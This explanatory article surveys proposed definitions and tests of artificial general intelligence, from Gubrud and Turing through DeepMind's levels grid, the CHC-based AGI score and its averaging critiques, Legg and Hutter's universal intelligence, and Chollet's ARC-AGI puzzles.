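# Defining AGI: proposed criteria, public bets and the search for an agreed test

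## What AGI means and what a definition has to do

Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree that it means artificial intelligence whose abilities are broad as well as strong, usually by comparison with people. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but nobody calls it AGI because it can do nothing else. A system that could do arithmetic, draft a lease, learn an unfamiliar board game and plan a house move, all about as well as a competent adult, would be a far better candidate.

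They disagree on almost everything more specific: which abilities count, how strong they must be, whom to compare them with, and who decides. For a long time this hardly mattered outside a small research community. Now, as Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, companies name AGI as their goal and the idea has steered trillions of dollars of investment. Yet when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field.

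### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Gubrud (1997). *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that machines able to build things molecule by molecule, together with AI able to stand in for people, could set off arms races that no balance of power would contain. This AI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or work the way a brain does. They mattered to Gubrud's argument because they could replace people, whose fatigue and occasional refusal to fight had always slowed weapons production and war.

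The phrase caught on from a separate suggestion a few years later, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title in "2002 or so" and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

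Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. But its opposite is "weak AI", a disparaging label for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the common element that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel liked "artificial general intelligence" only moderately, noting that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody is quite sure what intelligence is.

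The term AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction by researchers who felt that colleagues had lost sight of the original goal while working on games and other single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down. She says it divided the field into people doing the real thing and everybody else, although some of the "narrow" work later helped advance machine intelligence. On both accounts, AGI began as the name of an ambition, which didn't require a test for whether it had been achieved.

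The meaning of AGI has since changed. Mitchell notes that when robots kept struggling to handle ordinary objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to cover cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, which would exclude much of the work in Gubrud's mine. The expected level of ability has changed too. Many people now use AGI to mean something far beyond human ability, which the pioneers called artificial superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that level and generality are separate dimensions, since calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. If generality is all that counts, AGI arrived years ago. Someone who takes AGI to mean superintelligence can accept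 all the same facts about these models and still conclude that it hasn't arrived.

### From a loose description to a test

Goertzel and Pennachin's book offered a definition that began with the words "loosely speaking". As TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* quotes it, AGI means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. This conveys the general idea, but two people could watch a system for a month, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether its self-understanding was reasonable. An operational definition is meant to prevent such disagreements by stating which observations would show that a system qualifies and which would show that it does not.

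The mathematician Alan Turing made the most famous early attempt at this kind of replacement, decades before anyone spoke of AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering it by studying how people use the word "think" would reduce the matter to an opinion poll. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the more familiar version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing had sketched a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, *Intelligent Machinery*.

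Typing keeps voice and appearance out of it, while the questions can go almost anywhere. Turing's samples ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of two five-digit numbers. (The imagined reply to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong, as a person's might be.)

Retellings of Turing's paper often omit two details. First, Turing treated success in the game as sufficient but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet play badly because it was so unlike a person. Second, the figure people quote from the paper is a forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The game's standard is a comparison with the human players. Suppose interrogators identify the man and the woman correctly 60 per cent of the time, but are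 right 70 per cent of the time when a machine plays. The machine would meet Turing's forecast but still fail the game's standard, because interrogators were right more often than with the human players.

Language models now pass some versions of the Turing test. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) take this as clear evidence that passing the test is not enough to count as AGI, since in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

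That complaint assumes there is something for the test to miss. Percy Bridgman, the physicist who made operational definitions famous in 1927, sometimes wrote as though there could not be, holding that a concept is simply the set of operations we use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this view as extreme and outdated. It would make every test of AGI correct by definition. But Bridgman also made a more modest point that is useful here. We measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts, and that we are justified in calling both "length" because the methods agree wherever both can be used.

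The same AI systems, judged on the same evidence, can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or efficiency of learning. It could not be settled under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about replaced labor. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another assessor might score one or two of them differently.

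### The six parts

Much of that difference comes from choices that a short definition leaves unstated. Anyone who wants a verdict has to settle six things:

1. **Tasks:** what the system has to do.
2. **Human baseline:** the people, and the conditions they work under, with whom testers compare it.
3. **Test conditions:** the time, instructions, tools and surrounding software that the system gets.
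4. **Aggregation rule:** how results on many tasks become one score or one yes-or-no answer.
5. **Threshold:** how high the result has to be.
6. **Judge:** who runs the test and declares the outcome.

Turing's game clearly defines everything on the list except the threshold. The task is conversation on any subject, the baseline is the human player, the conditions are typed messages, the aggregate is the share of correct identifications, and the judge is the interrogator.

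Later definitions are often less complete. One popular definition, which Morris and colleagues trace to Legg and Goertzel, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues ask which tasks and which people it means. Nobody can list every task a general intelligence might perform, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks kept private, because a system trained on the questions may be recalling answers it could not have worked out.

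The choice of people to compare a system with can by itself decide the result. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a task that few adults can do at all, such as translating Portuguese into Japanese, a mediocre machine translator would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample but could still rank in the bottom half of people who know both languages.

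Test conditions can change a score by more than a new generation of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the standard harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees between steps. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 per cent. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, the same model would fail with the first harness and pass with the second. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede the awkward consequence that a system then counts as more intelligent when it is given a new tool, as a person would if handed a calculator.

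A definition also needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile of the human sample on nine abilities and the 5th percentile on a tenth, say long-term memory, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. Its average is the 86th percentile and its minimum is the 5th. The system is AGI if the rule is "above the human median on average", but it falls far short on memory if the rule is "above the human median on everything". Morris and colleagues ask for competence on "most" cognitive tasks and decline to name a percentage. They expect the figure to be very high but below 100, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

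Thresholds vary just as widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions. One, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to, or beyond, that of human intelligence. Another requires AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, so a system could meet the first definition for years without meeting the second.

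Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who may revise the criteria afterwards. A definition may be correct even if the company that wrote it profits from it, but that conflict of interest makes it a worse public standard.

### What the definition is for

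No setting of these six parts is best for every purpose. Researchers may want a shared goal, for which a rough description is often enough. Forecasters need an event that they can date afterwards from public evidence. Governments and laboratories may want a trigger for safeguards, which has to take effect before any harm occurs. The parties to a contract, or the audience for a company's announcement, need a definition that holds up when one side has a financial incentive to favor a particular answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an unserious definition that accurately describes this incentive when he told TRT World that in practice AGI might be the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its contractual obligations to Microsoft.

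A definition of AGI that suits one of these purposes can fail another. Suppose AGI counts as having arrived once AI performs half of a country's paid office work. A forecaster could use this definition, since a statistics agency can survey employers and publish a figure. Now suppose a laboratory finishes a system that can do all this work, but licensing rules, insurers and cautious customers keep it out of most offices for six years. Under the definition, AGI arrives only after those six years. That date would suit an economist predicting wages, but it would be six years too late for an official who wanted the system secured against theft and misuse from the moment it could do the work.

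The obvious fix is to change "performs" in the definition to "able to perform". Morris and colleagues recommend this because deployment depends on legal and social hurdles as well as on what the technology can do. The official now gets a warning in January, provided somebody tests the system, but the forecaster can no longer use the statistic. Whether a system *could* do half of all office work depends on which tests are run and how the results are interpreted, and two people with a bet or a contract between them will have good reason to interpret them differently.

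Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, think it is a mistake to search for a trigger. They argue that no threshold of capability brings sudden effects, because effects depend on the slow spread of a technology through society, so a declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" on any definition. If they are right, safeguards should depend on particular dangerous abilities rather than on AGI. The term is harder to abandon in existing agreements and bets, where a declaration of AGI has consequences because the parties have said it will.

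Most proposed definitions of AGI fall into three kinds. Some compare the breadth and level of a system's abilities with those of people. Others measure how quickly a system learns to do something new to it. The third kind is based on economic output and measures how much of people's paid work AI can do or already does.

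## Definitions that score breadth and level of ability

The best-known attempt to define AGI by breadth and level of ability came from Google DeepMind in 2023. Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions, including Turing's game and the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. A definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it, so it should not require consciousness or humanlike thinking. It should measure both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require a body. A system should qualify if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even if they are harder to mark than exam questions. The definition should also set out stages on the way to AGI, as well as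 the end point.

### The grid

Morris and colleagues then sorted AI systems into a grid. The rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one or a few clearly defined tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
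| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
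| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most of them and may be far better at some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They rate autonomy on a separate scale because an owner can still choose to use a very capable system as a mere tool.

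Some disputes about AGI arise partly because people use the term for different levels of the grid. People who held that language models were already AGI in 2023 had something like the Emerging level in mind. The loose definition that Legg and Goertzel popularized is closest to Competent, and OpenAI's criterion of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work is closest to Virtuoso.

Nobody can reliably place a general system on the grid, because Morris and colleagues did not supply the tasks. They called for a living benchmark, to be built by a wider range of organizations and disciplines. They also left open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. The entries in the grid are therefore estimates, and one of them looks wrong. The Expert level requires a system to match the top tenth of people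 who have the skill. Morris and colleagues give DALL-E 2 that rating because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people don't have the skill. DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and might not have reached the median among working illustrators.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves unclear how many failures would disqualify a system. It says a tester can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But it also says the pass mark will probably be below 100 per cent. If the mark were 90 per cent, a system could fail fifty tasks on a benchmark of at least five hundred and still pass, so a skeptic who found those failures would not have disproved the claim.

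The grid's columns are also coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the grid for classing every system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of tasks that DeepMind's grid lacked. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known skeptics. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They score systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI.

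The list comes from psychology. For more than a century psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC, openly or not. Kevin McGrew, who merged the two older theories behind it, is one of the 33. McGrew had listed 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch, and made ten domains for machines out of the rest.

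Each domain is worth ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
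| Working memory | Holding text, sounds or images in mind and altering them | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time, control of a mouse | 3 | 3 |
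| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what somebody else believes), and one each for planning and adaptation. In a sample planning question, the model has to plan a fourteen-day trip to three cities, with only certain direct flights available and a friend to meet in Bucharest. GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction, none for adaptation, and full marks for the rest. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

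How the points are divided affects the score a good deal. In the auditory domain, speech recognition is worth four points and rhythm only one. GPT-5 scores six out of ten in this domain despite getting zero for rhythm, musical judgment and telling similar speech sounds apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in words, with sample questions, and usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This gives some protection against companies that train a model on the test questions, because graders can write new ones. Graders must also use judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

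The "well-educated adult" is a high standard. Sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral calculus problem. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent means mastery of everything on the list, not having a college degree. Many graduates would fall short, but it's hard to say by how much because the published scores cover only two models and don't include people.

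### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, although most people would find the tasks easy. The tasks include naming somebody you met yesterday, recalling the grocery list, summarizing the film you saw last weekend and following a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week.

A language model can often do such things if all the relevant text is in front of it, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not count that as storage. They call it a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses a strength (here, the amount of text it can take in at once) to cover for an ability it lacks. Another example is a model that searches for facts because it can't reliably recall them. They argue that these workarounds are brittle and use a lot of computing power, and that long inputs fail on jobs that build up days or weeks of context. They suggest that a real memory might be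 a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience.

*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that switching off external tools for the memory test decides the result in advance, because GPT-5 is then bound to score zero. The post distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100 per cent from the claim that all would, and rejects the second because a system might do everything an educated adult does while relying on a workaround that the test forbids.

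The critic has a point. People rely on notebooks and calendars, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. Testers could find out whether a model's notes are good enough for weeks of work by giving it a job that lasts for weeks and allowing it to use notes. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect predict that the model would fail, and they may be right, but they give it a zero without testing that prediction.

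### Averages and missing abilities

How much the zero lowers the overall score also depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 0 per cent in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the sum of the scores divided by ten, is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 per cent. A second system that scores 90 per cent in every domain gets 90 per cent by either method. If the first system lacks long-term memory, most employers would prefer the second, even though the two have the same arithmetic mean.

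Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example to warn about their own total score. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its power, but that comparison fits poorly with a score that simply adds up the parts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that a system with a jagged profile that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 per cent.

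The choice of average makes no difference at 100 per cent, because every kind of average gives 100 only when all ten domains are at 100, but it matters for lower scores. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the scores to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining progress would come from ordinary research and engineering. In the same essay, Adam Khoja, who is one of the 33, forecast a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95 with full marks in nine domains and half marks in memory storage. That would not meet the definition, though some people would call it AGI.

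Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the same ten scores. It uses a family of averages that depend on a number, p. Write each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, raise it to the power p, take the ordinary average of the ten results, and then undo the power:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. If a system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 10 per cent in one, M(p) is 91 per cent when p is 1, 79 per cent when p is 0 and 53 per cent when p is −1. Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. In this example the average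 is about 77 per cent.

Zero has no negative powers, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5 then gets 58 per cent when p is 1, 50 per cent when p is 0.5, 16 per cent when p is 0 and almost nothing when p is −0.5 or below. The 58 per cent is one point above the current total of 57 because Fourati started from an earlier total. The average over the range is 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

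The 16 per cent depends almost entirely on that one millionth. With a true zero, the geometric mean would be 0 per cent, and with one thousandth it would be about 31 per cent. The 24 per cent is much less sensitive, since a true zero would reduce it only to about 22 per cent. But that measure still penalises a single zero heavily, giving only about 36 per cent to a system with full marks in nine domains and a true zero in the tenth.

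GPT-5's low result therefore comes mainly from its memory score. When Fourati raised the memory storage score from 0 to 30 per cent and left the other scores unchanged, the arithmetic mean rose by only three points, but the stricter score rose from 24 to roughly 55 per cent.

The result also depends on how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, though later versions of CHC separate them, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. If we merge the two, GPT-5 scores 20 per cent for long-term memory and has no zero in any domain. Its arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61 per cent, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54 per cent.

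Fourati also found zeros within the domains. GPT-5's 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19 per cent with a weighted geometric mean and 5 per cent with an unweighted one, because the model scores zero on card sorting, which is worth a single point. A more finely divided list of abilities is more likely to include a zero.

As outside support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. These results are closer to the model's 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. GPT-4's 7 per cent is similarly close to the 6 per cent it scored on another hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the match depends on how hard the tests' designers chose to make them, and would disappear if the puzzles were easier.

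Fourati is still right that a total can hide a missing ability. A simpler remedy is to set a minimum for each domain and not calculate a total.

### Ten percentiles and no total

DeepMind's second framework, from March 2026, comes close to that. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
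- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' in ways that would affect a score. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 57 points, just over half of them for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues don't make any of these a separate faculty, and they treat knowledge as part of memory. They do include attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it throughout.

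Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people and hard for AI, in several formats so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the share of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. A system that does better on attention than 620 out of 1,000 people is at the 62nd percentile for attention.

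The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system that scores below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They do not say which of these profiles would count as AGI.

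Most people would fail a test that required them to be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be higher. Even so, using this test as the threshold for AGI would require a system to be better rounded than a typical adult.

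Burnell and colleagues also handle memory differently, asking how well a system keeps track of information over time by whatever means. Since they allow built-in tools, a system that kept good notes could do well, where Hendrycks and colleagues would see a contortion. But a system that looks up every historical date has shown only that it can search. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide which tools to allow.

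Nobody appears to have published scores for a 2026 model on either framework. The three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems. Good private tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition did not yet exist, so Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to build them. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still uses scores from their table. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better than 57 per cent, especially on memory, if it runs in a harness that lets it act on its own. That estimate is reasonable but untested. The 57 per cent describes a model from 2025, so it doesn't show how far today's models are from AGI.

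### Whether tests for people work on machines

CHC's groups of abilities come from findings about how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ in other ways. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering things from one day to the next, a combination that would suggest a neurological problem in a person.

Morris and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for computers. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the objection more precise by separating the uses of a CHC score. Describing how a system did on a set of tasks takes little more than careful sampling and marking. Treating the score as a sign of some underlying capacity requires evidence that the scores relate to one another among AI systems as the theory predicts. Using it to predict how the system will do elsewhere requires a further check on new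 cases. Evidence for one use doesn't automatically support the next, and a strong statistical link between a test and a factor doesn't reveal any mechanism inside the system.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied AI systems as a population, comparing 591 models on 12 tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite their work as showing that many abilities rise together with the amount of computing used in training. This resembles the g factor in people, but it may only mean that bigger models are better at most things. If many of the models are modified copies of the same few originals, they are also not independent cases in the way that 591 people would be.

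Aguilera Briones adds that the proponents of a definition based on CHC theory still choose how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the domains, what memory the system may use and how to combine the results. The theory does fix the list of domains, which they can't easily change to suit themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply to some of this in their paper, arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence and that CHC is the best-tested account of human abilities. They grant that their weights are one choice among many and that others could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI and that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing, hearing or touching it. They call their list a starting point and expect to revise it.

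These replies are good enough if the list is only a checklist. If AGI means matching people across the full range of human abilities, the right checklist is a list of what people can do, however those abilities cluster in machines. But the replies are not enough for anyone who wants to know what a score implies outside the test. An employer who hires someone with high marks in reasoning can draw on decades of research into how such people perform at work. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to AI systems' performance on real tasks.

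## Definitions that measure how well a system learns something new

Some researchers think that scoring a system's existing abilities is a mistake, because a system can have thousands of skills and still fail at a problem that nobody prepared it for. They define intelligence as the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks, and regard skills as its product.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they make the range as wide as they can. It includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, from tic-tac-toe to a stock market. In each one the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. Its intelligence is:

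Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent.
- **μ** is an environment, and **Σ** means adding up the results for all of them.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
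- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose only two environments exist, a maze with a complexity of 3 bits and a card game with a complexity of 5. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B expects 0.5 and 0.9:

A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.116

B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.091

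A counts as more intelligent than B, even though B has the higher unweighted average, because the maze has four times the weight of the card game.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The weights have to shrink somehow, or the sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite, but they needn't shrink according to program length. A hospital ward matters more to most people than a maze does, however long a program is needed to simulate the ward.

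Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of K(μ), we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever without giving an answer, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. We can keep finding shorter programs for an environment without ever knowing whether we have the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and estimate it from a sample of environments.

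### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence depends only on the rewards an agent collects. An agent that works out a maze for itself scores no higher than one whose designers built in the route. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a measure should distinguish the two. His reason was that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that skill shows little about how the system would handle a different task.

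Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, the formula is an average, over some range of tasks, of:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder when the task is less like anything the system practiced on. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is what it took in while learning. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. They would score the same on a test of card-playing, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

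Someone who only wants a good card player has no reason to care whether its skill came from extensive training or efficient learning. Relying on extensive training is a problem when the tasks are hard to foresee, or when nobody has the data to train for them. If companies could foresee and train for nearly everything people want done, a system might replace most workers while scoring poorly on Chollet's measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker likes Chollet's definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence.

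### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. As a practical substitute, he created a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another, so knowing more is less of an advantage.

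Each puzzle typically has two to six pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that the rule might be to move objects as if gravity were pulling them, or to remove everything except the largest structure. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the designers want every version of the test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

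The best program in a 2020 contest solved only about 20 per cent of the puzzles. For years, making language models bigger hardly improved scores. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which may require combining several rules or applying them in sequence. People need about five minutes for each puzzle. The winning entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent.

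Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to learn, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. A company can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare numbers, the model's reasoning mentioned the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colors.

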